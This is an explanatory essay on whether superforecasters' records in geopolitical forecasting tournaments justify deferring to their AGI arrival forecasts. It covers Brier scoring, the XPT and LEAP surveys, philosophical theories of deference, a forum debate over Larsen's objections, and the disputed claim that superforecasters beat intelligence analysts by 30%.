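# Whether superforecasters' geopolitical track records justify deference on AGI arrival dates

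## Superforecasters, AGI dates and the meaning of deference

A superforecaster is someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The term comes from a tournament whose questions were mostly about world politics and were resolved within a year. Researchers have since asked superforecasters a much longer-range question, which is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work. Anyone who has to plan around AGI but can't work out a date alone has some reason to defer to superforecasters' dates. People disagree about whether a good record in geopolitics justifies that deference.

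### Selection and scoring

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to a review of the project by the research group AI Impacts, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The events were generally between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would fall between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of online volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together for the next year.

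Roughly 70% of one year's superforecasters placed in the top 2% again the next year, compared with the approximately 2% expected from luck alone. Teamwork may explain some of this, since people in teams were on average more accurate than people working alone. But across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, so the tournament was clearly measuring lasting differences between forecasters.

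A forecast can be scored only if someone can determine what happened. Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known, and a good question specifies in advance what will count as a yes. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

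Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Shading a forecast to look bold or cautious therefore worsens the expected score.

IARPA's tournament used Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", doubling the score on a two-way question. On that scale the best superforecaster of the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, or roughly 0.07 on the scale above. AI Impacts compares this to a person who always said 93% and was right 93% of the time, who would do about as well. Someone who always said 80% and was right 80% of the time would score 0.32, around the middle of the field.

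### The AGI forecasts

Superforecasters first gave AGI dates with rewards for accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. This wording avoids having to define AGI by relying on one person's judgement. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the superforecasters' median probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

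For another XPT question, forecasters had to name the year in which a single AI system would first do four things: reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to unmask it, answer questions well across many fields, do well on job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. After the tournament, the institute ran a survey, without rewards or group discussion, that used two economic definitions. In the survey, "AGI" meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. "Transformative AI" meant a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous yearly peak.

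| What has to happen | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (by 2030 / 2050 / 2100) | 1% / 20.5% / 74.8% | 3% / 45.5% / 85% | 9% / 46% / 87% |
| One system passes the four-part checklist (median year) | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AI can fully substitute for human labour, or equivalent (by 2070) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| World output exceeds 115% of its earlier peak (by 2070) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

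The Bostrom row is based on small samples of about 30 superforecasters, 12 to 15 experts of all kinds, and only five AI specialists. The ranges are also wide. On the checklist question, the superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120.

A more awkward problem is that the rows don't fit together well. Superforecasters gave about one chance in five of AGI by 2050 on the Bostrom question and about one in eight by 2070 in the later survey. Those figures would be inconsistent if they described the same event, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2070. The different definitions can explain a gap like that, but not all of the inconsistencies. In the survey, the superforecasters' median probability for the jump in world output was 3% by 2100, slightly lower than their figure for the same jump by 2070. Hadshar also points out that about 26% of them put AGI by 2070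 at even odds or better, while about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years. Someone who wants to defer to the superforecasters of 2022 has to choose a question first, and the choice can move the answer by decades.

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, with "top human performance" as the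 bar and no limit on cost. Getting from the level of a very good professional to that of the best one alive could take some years. The panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, the year. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047, and the median expert answered 80% and 2050.

The superforecasters' median of 2047 implies about a 40% chance of AGI by that year, not even odds. The panelists gave the date on the assumption that the panel does come to agree before 2100, and they put only 80% on that assumption, so the overall chance by 2047 is about half of 80%. This is approximate because the 80% and the 2047 are medians of separate answers, and medians do not multiply exactly. For the experts, the institute published more of the curve, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, given that it happens. Multiplying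 by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points puts the experts' overall even-odds date near 2057. The superforecasters' overall even-odds date must also fall after 2047, but a median alone is not enough to calculate how long after.

This is a large change from the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question. The probability they gave to AGI by mid-century rose from about 20% to about 40% in three and a half years, while their probability for 2100 hardly changed. The comparison is loose, because the definitions differ and the forecasters may not be the same people. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date on the checklist question was 14 years later than the experts', but in 2026 their median was three years earlier. Deferring to one LEAP group rather than the other now makes little difference to the expected date.

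The wider dispute is now with people who expect much earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. The post also describes many people revising their dates in November 2026, after the AI evaluator METR reported on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. The LEAP figures date from the spring, so they do not reflect that report.

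Sentinel, a small team that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophe, did move its date. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) describes how the team's forecast for superhuman AI, a higher bar than AGI, went from 2031 to about 2028. For the 2031 forecast, Sentinel had in mind a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", and assumed no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. That date was the median of five forecasters' own medians, which were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. With so few forecasters, one different answer could move the date by years. If one of the two who said 2030 had said 2040, the group's date would have been 2038. When a reader asked for a more exact definition, Sentinel replied that this was not worth much worry in a periodical. The reader answered that a personal median could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away,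 depending on the definition.

Most of Sentinel's forecasters seem to be superforecasters. Sentinel draws them from Samotsvety, a forecasting team that came first in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of a public tournament called INFER, and it labels three of the four people on its team page as superforecasters. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* confirms the title for two of them, Vidur Kapur and Tolga Bilge. It lists Sentinel's head of foresight, Nuño Sempere, without the title but with the second-best all-time record on INFER. Forecasters have continued to receive the title since IARPA's tournament ended. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, holds it as a trademark, and one Samotsvety member has had it only since 2021. However, Sentinel did not name the five people behind its 2031 date, and they chose to work on catastrophes. Their median is therefore weaker evidence than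 a forecast by superforecasters in general, even though most of the group seem to be superforecasters.

Samotsvety's forecasts show more sharply that superforecasters' views on AGI depend on which superforecasters one asks. Several people on the Samotsvety side are superforecasters, and Hadshar records the group's forecasts as of January 2023 as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. About three months earlier, the XPT superforecasters had given 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. Some of the gap comes from the definition, because Samotsvety's AGI only had to pass a Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. Some may come from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two dates. But these differences seem unlikely to fully explain a thirtyfold gap on 2030.

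### What it means to defer

Deferring means moving one's probability toward someone else's because of who they are, whether or not one can judge their reasons. A reader who initially put 60% on Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, and then learned that the superforecasters put it at 20.5%, could decide to defer but would still have to decide how far to move and what to do next.

The reader could adopt the forecast of 20.5% as their own. Most people rightly treat weather forecasts this way. It makes sense when the reader's own reasons add nothing to what the forecasters have already considered, or when the reader cannot tell good reasons from bad ones. It also requires the most trust in the forecasters, because it makes no allowance for their being worse at predicting AGI dates than at the geopolitical questions that earned them the title of superforecaster.

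Giving the forecast some weight is a weaker form of deference. With equal weights, the reader's estimate becomes about 40%, and with a quarter of the weight on the superforecasters, about 50%. The weight should reflect how reliable each side is on questions like this one, so a geopolitical record matters only if it is evidence of that reliability. The method of averaging also matters, especially when a probability is near zero. If the reader's figure for 2030 is 31% and the superforecasters' is 1%, the plain average is 16%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 6%.

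The reader could also take the forecast as a starting point and adjust it for further evidence. A probability of 20.5% is odds of about 0.26 to 1. If the reader thinks that AI progress since October 2022 was three times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2050 as in one where it doesn't, the odds triple to 0.77 to 1, or a probability of 44%. Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to begin with how often such things have happened before, then adjust for the particulars. But adjusting the forecast risks counting evidence twice. XPT teams had already cited impressive recent progress, and progress faster than forecasters had predicted, as reasons for early dates, so the 20.5% already includes what AI had done by October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month after the forecasts closed, so the reader can count it as new evidence.

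People arguing about superforecasters and AGI often confuse these policies. Even if nobody should adopt the 1% figure, it may still deserve some weight, and that alone would not show that anyone should plan on it.

AI Impacts thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills that are useful well beyond geopolitics. Those who would not defer argue that AGI forecasts differ greatly from the questions that tested those habits. The horizon is decades instead of months, and no AGI question has resolved, so nobody has a score on one. The technology has no precedent, so it is hard to say which past cases a forecaster should start from. The date may also depend on technical facts that a generalist does not know. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated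 the previous 18 months of AI progress more than anyone else.

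## When a track record is a reason to defer

Most people who need an AGI date cannot check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to judge the forecasters instead. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, third parties' opinions of the experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and past track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these.

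Goldman argues that non-experts can check an expert's record because some questions are hard to answer before the event and easy afterwards. Few people today can say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will know. A person who keeps answering such questions correctly in advance probably has some knowledge or method that other people lack. IARPA's tournament worked on the same principle. Once 2013 was over, for example, people could find out whether an incident in the South China Sea had killed someone without being experts on the region.

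But a record of this kind shows expertise only in its own domain. Correct eclipse predictions are good evidence that someone knows astronomy but very little evidence that they can choose the right medicine. Laypeople can't yet tell which forecasts of AGI's arrival date are right, and nobody will need the forecasts by the time they can.

Besides track records, Goldman counts experts' interests and biases as evidence about whom to trust. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Employees of AI companies often own shares whose value depends on people expecting rapid progress, while a typical superforecaster presumably has much less at stake. This is a reason to listen to superforecasters regardless of their geopolitical record.

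Agreement among superforecasters is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose an adviser is twice as likely to predict that AGI will arrive after 2050 when that is true as when it is false. Hearing this prediction should double the odds that AGI will arrive after 2050. The same prediction from a second, equally reliable adviser working independently would double them again. But if the second adviser copied the first, the second prediction wouldn't change the odds, however accurate both advisers are. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The XPT superforecasters discussed the questions in teams, so the opinions of 80 of them are probably worth far fewer than 80 independent opinions.

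### Trusting someone's probabilities

Recognizing someone as an expert doesn't always justify adopting their probabilities exactly. That rule, which philosophers call Reflection, fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure of being the best person to ask about AGI. A reader who assumes that the forecaster is the best person to ask must, under that assumption, be 100% sure of it, but following Reflection would mean adopting the forecaster's 70%. Sensible superforecasters should have such doubts about AGI, so a theory of deference has to allow for them.

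Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, replace Reflection with a rule about decisions. On their account, a reader defers to an expert if, for any choice whatever, the reader would expect to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using the reader's own. The reader's goals stay the same. More exactly, take any set of options, and let *S* be the plan of choosing whichever option looks best on the expert's probabilities, which the reader has not yet seen. The condition, which they call Value, is

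E(*S*) ≥ E(*O*) for every option *O* in the set,

where E is the expected payoff on the reader's current probabilities. The condition has to hold for every possible set of options.

Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity *X* and any number *c*, if the reader learned only that the expert's estimate of *X* was at least *c*, the reader's own estimate would become at least *c*:

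E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *c*) ≥ *c*.

The same goes for "at most". The proof covers cases with finitely many possibilities. Readers can apply the condition to AGI by asking how likely they would think AGI by 2050 is if all they knew of superforecasters' views was that they put it at 25% or less. A reader who would still say 40% does not fully trust superforecasters on this question, and there are some decisions this reader should not hand over to them.

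Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every measure of accuracy that rewards honest reporting. A better expected Brier score is not enough, even though Brier scores are the main evidence of superforecasters' skill. The following bet is adapted from one of the paper's examples. A reader gives an event a 40% chance and expects an adviser to say either 90% or 40%, with equal probability. The reader also thinks the event happens 80% of the time when the adviser says 90%, and never when the adviser says 40%. The adviser's expected Brier score is then 0.165, clearly better than the reader's 0.24. Suppose a ticket costs 85 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. The reader alone would refuse it, but an adviser who had said 90% would buy it and lose five cents on average.

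Very low probabilities make this problem worse. If a forecaster gives 1% to events that happen 5% of the time, the error adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, which hardly anyone would notice in a tournament. But some precautions are worth taking against a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 but not a 1% chance. A good average score is therefore weak support for the superforecasters' 1% on the Bostrom question, even if forecasting AGI is similar to forecasting geopolitics.

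Deference usually covers only some questions. *Local Trust*, a post that explains the theory for a general audience, gives the example of the US National Weather Service. People should use its rain forecasts, but they should probably ignore it if it began to forecast Nvidia's share price ten years ahead. The post also shows that trusting someone on a subject does not require copying their estimates. In its example, a reader who gives rain a 40% chance moves to 70% after Alice, an excellent but slightly overconfident forecaster, says 75%. The reader would still rather let Alice handle any bet on rain than rely on the original 40%. For limited deference of this kind, Dorst and colleagues found that letting an expert make the decisions on a question implies trusting the expert's estimates on it. They conjectured that the converse also holds.

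### The assumption of transfer

A record in geopolitics supports deference on AGI only if the skill behind the record transfers from one subject to the other. Suppose that a reader gives AGI by a certain year the probability *b*, and that an adviser with an excellent geopolitical record gives it *a*. Let *t* be the chance that the adviser's skill transfers. If it does, the reader would adopt *a*. If it does not, the reader would learn nothing from the forecast and stay at *b*. The reader's new probability should therefore be

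*p* = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*.

The weight on the adviser's estimate, *a*, is the chance of transfer, *t*, and the remaining weight goes to *b*. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 40%, the combined estimate is 9% + 4% = 13% when *t* is 0.9, and 3% + 28% = 31% when *t* is 0.3.

The result matters most when someone has to act. Many plans are worth carrying out only if the probability of AGI by some year is above a certain cutoff. Depending on the cutoff, the reader could go wrong by following the adviser or by ignoring the adviser:

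| Chance of transfer | Reader's new probability | Cutoffs where using the adviser's 10% gives the wrong decision | Cutoffs where keeping the original 40% gives the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13% | 10% to 13% | 13% to 40% |
| 0.67 | 20% | 10% to 20% | 20% to 40% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 10% to 31% | 31% to 40% |

More evidence from geopolitics does little to help a reader who doubts that forecasting skill transfers to AGI. Suppose the reader is 90% sure that the adviser's record reflects skill rather than luck, and gives that skill a 30% chance of transferring. The adviser's weight is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the reader's new probability is about 32%. If further tournaments removed all doubt about luck, the weight would rise to 0.3 and the probability would fall to 31%. Doubling the chance of transfer instead would lower it to about 24%. Superforecasters' impressive consistency from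 year to year is mostly evidence that their record isn't luck.

The formula simplifies by assuming that an adviser whose skill does not transfer tells us nothing. Skill could transfer in part, or an adviser could be wrong in a predictable direction. If superforecasters reliably predicted AI milestones later than they happened, we could still learn from their dates by correcting them, just as the reader corrects Alice's 75%. The value of *t* has to be the chance of transfer after hearing the forecast, because a very strange forecast is some evidence that the skill has not transferred.

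A track record alone isn't enough to set a value for *t*. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post about choosing whom to trust, contrasts looking only at experts' past accuracy with looking at how they reach their conclusions. Looking at their reasoning gives a better idea of how far their expertise generalises. Superforecasters' success should carry over to AGI if it comes from being careful with probabilities and changing their minds readily, but much less if it comes from knowing how rarely governments fall.

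### Larsen's four grounds

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, began a forum exchange by arguing that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. In the formula, Larsen's *t* is close to zero.

Larsen accepts four grounds for deferring to someone. The first is a visible record in the domain of the question, because people who are right about their own subject often have wild views about other subjects. The second is membership of a group that selects strongly for true beliefs about the subject, as mathematics does. Larsen gives this less weight in fields such as philosophy and psychology, where it is harder to verify who is right. The third is repeatedly making sound arguments that change the mind of the person deferring, and the fourth is being honest and much more intelligent than that person. Even great intelligence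 is an imperfect guide, since many of the cleverest people of a few centuries ago were superstitious.

Larsen thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI. They have underestimated AI's scores on benchmark tests, and tournaments select people less strongly than mathematics does. The few superforecasters Larsen had talked to about AI seemed reasonable but did not know much about it. Larsen thought that being a superforecaster, as a sign of intelligence, was no better a reason to defer than a perfect score on the SAT, the US college admissions test. Larsen conceded that benchmark scores may be weak evidence of AI's effects on the world, and knew of no systematic superforecasts of things like AI revenue, but doubted they would have been good.

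The comparison with mathematicians seems a little unfair. A tournament scores every answer, so it selects for accuracy on its own questions about as openly as any institution does. But superforecasters haven't been selected for accuracy about AI, a gap Larsen had already pointed out in their record. Another participant made a different complaint about selection, guessing that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. If that guess is roughly right, the superforecaster title does little to distinguish its holders from the specialists who disagree with them.

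The same participant suggested a spectrum of questions running from geopolitics to chess. Predicting which chess move will win is a kind of forecasting, but everyone would ask a chess expert rather than a superforecaster. Most people would also trust an experienced grantmaker over a superforecaster to predict how a grant will turn out. On this view, a superforecaster's advantage depends more on how specialised and complex a question is than on how soon it resolves. The participant was unsure where long-range AI forecasts fall on the spectrum. These forecasts seem to be a mixture, since whether current training methods can produce AGI looks more like a chess question, while whether governments will restrict the technology looks more like a geopolitical one.

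### Superforecasters as a starting point

The fullest reply came from a participant who thought Larsen's criticisms were fair but incomplete. The participant argued that the world is very hard to predict and that people often overrate expertise in complex subjects. AI forecasts can depend on technology, regulation and diffusion (how quickly people and businesses adopt the technology) all at once, and nobody has a track record across all three together. A "domain expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. If so, nobody, including Larsen, has the domain-specific track record that Larsen demands.

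The strength of this reply depends on how AGI is defined. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that is cheap enough to compete with professionals, so forecasting its arrival involves costs and markets as well as research. The XPT's checklist requires only that one system pass four tests. Diffusion matters little for that, and a specialist's knowledge of what AI systems can do should count for more.

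The participant also disagreed with Larsen about fields where it is hard to verify who is right. That difficulty is a reason to trust one's own reasoning less, as well as other people's. An aggregate of several partly independent forecasts is probably better than one person's view, even an expert's. People often conclude that they should rely more on themselves when a field has no clear experts. The participant thought this was true to a small degree but massively overrated.

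On this argument, we should therefore start with the superforecasters and let their misses on AI move us some distance towards the specialists who have done better, among whom the participant counted Larsen. The participant wanted someone to work out how far. We can do this roughly with invented numbers. Suppose the superforecasters' probability is 10%, the specialists' is 40%, and the odds that the superforecasters' skill transfers to AI are two to one. Weighting the two figures by these odds gives 20%. Suppose also that a bad miss on AI is three times as likely if the skill does not transfer. One miss then changes the odds to 2 to 3 and raises the probability to 28%. Three independent misses change the odds to 2 to 27 and raise it to 38%, nearly the specialists' figure.

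How much the misses matter depends on how many of them are independent. If superforecasters underestimated three benchmarks for a single reason, such as not foreseeing how much AI companies would spend on training, that is closer to one miss than to three. The misses also have to concern things that affect when AGI arrives. The participant thought that how fast AI masters benchmarks was less relevant to AI risk than Larsen supposed, and that Larsen's point about revenue was stronger.

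### The charge of circularity

The same participant called part of Larsen's case somewhat circular. Larsen had dismissed superforecasters' appeals to base rates, such as how rarely new technologies cause extinction, arguing that strong arguments about AI itself made those appeals obsolete. But superforecasters do not accept those arguments, so Larsen was assuming one side of the dispute was right in order to dismiss the other.

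Larsen replied that the main disagreement is about which base rate to use, since AI is more like a new species than a normal technology. Larsen also admitted to dismissing superforecasters' views based on Larsen's own, but denied that this was circular. Sound arguments are one good reason to defer to someone, and listeners have to judge for themselves whether arguments are sound. Superforecasters had not given arguments that Larsen judged sound, so Larsen lacked this reason to defer but may still have had others.

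This answer seems right, but it establishes less than Larsen's conclusion needs. Someone who finds a superforecaster's arguments weak lacks one reason to defer, but doesn't yet have a reason not to, and still has to decide how much weight to give the record. They can legitimately treat an implausible forecast as evidence against transfer, but the effect should usually be limited. If the odds again start at two to one in favor of transfer, and an adviser with real skill on AGI would be half as likely to say 10% as an adviser without it, the odds drop to even and the probability rises from 20% to 25%. To reach 38% this way, one would have to think a skilled adviser almost thirty times less likely to say 10% than an unskilled one, which already assumes that the superforecasters are wrong.

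Larsen's answer is also of little use to a layperson. Goldman points out that scientists often assess one another by their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has no such opinions. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* likewise calls settling the issue for oneself extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a significant edge. A layperson who rejects superforecasters because Larsen finds their arguments weak is deferring to Larsen, whose own record then needs the same scrutiny. Goldman suggests that laypeople who cannot tell whether rebuttals are correct can still notice when one side keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no rebuttal in return. This evidence can mislead, since a practised debater can look better informed than they are.

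### Deference within a group

Larsen also thinks people should defer less in general, because deference harms group reasoning. When everyone keeps adjusting towards everyone else, people produce fewer new ideas and mistakes spread. Many end up with beliefs they understand less clearly than the people who first held them. Larsen would therefore have people state the views they reached by their own reasoning, even if those views are less accurate on average.

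Goldman's result about copied opinions supports the worry. Suppose ten people independently arrive at 40%, read the superforecasters' 10%, and move to 20%. Someone who then asks all ten will hear 20% from each, and could mistake the influence of one forecast for ten independent confirmations of a low figure. The questioner would have learned more from the ten original estimates.

The participant who defended superforecasters agreed that this kind of cascade is bad but doubted that independent reasoning prevents groupthink. People in the same community tend to read the same material and look for the same counterarguments, so their views are less independent than they feel. Giving up deference is also unrealistic. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a list of suggestions for deferring with less danger, points out that everyone already defers on most questions. The participant tentatively suggested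 a compromise in which people argue from their own views but give other people's views some weight when they act. Each of the ten people above would then say 40% in discussion, make clear that this leaves out the superforecasters' view, and plan on 20%.

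## Tournament results on political and economic questions

The case for trusting superforecasters on AGI begins with how well they did in IARPA's ACE tournament. IARPA wanted better ways to weight and combine intelligence analysts' judgements, so the discovery of unusually accurate amateurs was something of a by-product. Five university-based teams competed, each with its own forecasters and methods.

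*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which 199 questions closed. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of 102. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

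The Good Judgment Project easily won IARPA's forecasting tournament. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes Tetlock as reporting that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. Kokotajlo takes these percentages to be reductions in the Brier score. Because the score squares each error, a 60% reduction means that typical errors were about 37% smaller, and a 78% reduction means about 53% smaller. That is still a large margin between teams with the same questions and the same news.

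### Skill and luck

Forecasters who rank highest among thousands have probably had some luck, so their accuracy should move closer to the average the following year. The correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next gives a rough estimate of how far the superforecasters should have fallen. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean, and the next year they should be only about 0.65 × 2.4 = 1.6 standard deviations better.

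Mellers and colleagues' paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, two years in a row, when they had been expected to decline. Some individuals dropped out of the top 2%, but the group kept its lead.

The superforecasters' second-year lead was surprisingly strong, probably because the project changed their circumstances when it gave them the title. It put the 60 best performers of the first year in five elite teams of 12. Because it did not choose the members at random, it is impossible to tell exactly how much of the lead came from the forecasters themselves and how much from working with strong teammates. The elite teams presumably made up for first-year luck that did not last. Superforecasters who answer a survey alone would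 lose the part of their advantage that came from the teams.

The second-year scores, on IARPA's doubled Brier scale, show the size of the lead on questions that were open for at least a month.

| Second-year group | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
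| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Someone who always said 85% and was right 85% of the time would score 0.25, while doing the same at 64% would give a score of 0.46. Kokotajlo quotes a similar comparison from all four years, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

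### What training, teams and aggregation added

The project assigned most of its volunteers to conditions at random, so its results on training and teamwork are unusually good evidence of cause and effect. The training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to imagine a wider range of futures. The other, which worked better, taught them to look for reference classes, average estimates from polls and models, and avoid biases such as overconfidence. Team members could share information and criticise one another's reasoning online.

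Training and teamwork both improved accuracy in both years. In the middle two weeks of second-year questions, training alone lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.36, and training plus an ordinary team lowered it to 0.28. Superforecasters scored 0.19. A short course and an ordinary team therefore gave volunteers a little over half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained people working alone. The benefits of training and teams remained when Mellers and colleagues allowed for how late people made their first forecasts and how often they updated them.

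The training result is probably the tournament's most encouraging one for anyone who hopes that forecasting skill transfers to AGI. A short lesson in general reasoning methods, which did not have to cover any particular country's politics, made people more accurate about many kinds of events for the rest of the year. Kokotajlo adds that people who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on others, even though the questions were fairly diverse. We wouldn't expect either result if the skill were only knowledge of particular countries.

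Knowledge of politics also mattered. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants who had made more than 150,000 forecasts. The participants were well above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The best forecasters scored higher still on both, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. A superforecaster therefore brought some subject knowledge to the Berlusconi question, but may bring much less to a question about machine learning.

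When trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. A forecaster can apply this method to Italian prime ministers by counting how often they lose office, but it is harder to apply to AGI, which has no obvious comparison class.

*Forecasting Tournaments* lists four ways in which the project beat the simple average of the crowd: training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and markets, elite teams, and fine-tuned aggregation algorithms. Aggregation is not a skill that any forecaster has, which matters for the most famous claim about superforecasters.

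### The claim about intelligence analysts

Superforecasters are often said to have beaten intelligence analysts by 30%. The figure first became public in November 2013, when David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. People usually cite later research by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Analysts traded on the outcomes of questions, and the market price served as the group's forecast.

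Goldstein and colleagues compared the analysts with a formula called "all surveys logit", not with superforecasters alone. The formula combined forecasts from the project's survey participants, who included thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good past accuracy, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1.

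The final step, known as extremising, can improve a score a lot without anyone knowing anything new. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, because each forecaster has allowed for only one clue. The formula corrects for this by stretching the average on the log-odds scale:

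log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* × the average of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where each *p* is one person's forecast, *P* is the combined forecast and *a* is a number above 1. In the example, *a* = 2 gives 84%. If such events do happen 84% of the time, answering 84% instead of 70% lowers the expected Brier score from 0.152 to 0.131, an improvement of about 14%.

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argue that differences in aggregation explain part of the 30% gap. Their best evidence is that people from the same pool of volunteers did better or worse depending on how their forecasts were combined. The project's best formula clearly beat the analysts' market, its own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Nobody has applied the winning formula to individual forecasts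 from the analysts, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain.

Goldstein and colleagues also picked the formula after seeing the results of many methods, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the formula, so the effect was probably small.

The claim survived for years partly because the project's own researchers repeated it. A 2017 paper by Mellers and others said superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30%. After a reader challenged this in the comments on Leech and Yagudin's review, a representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the comparison had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published a clarification and admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion.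 They put the formula's advantage at 34.7%, over 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also don't know what Ignatius saw, since fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the article appeared.

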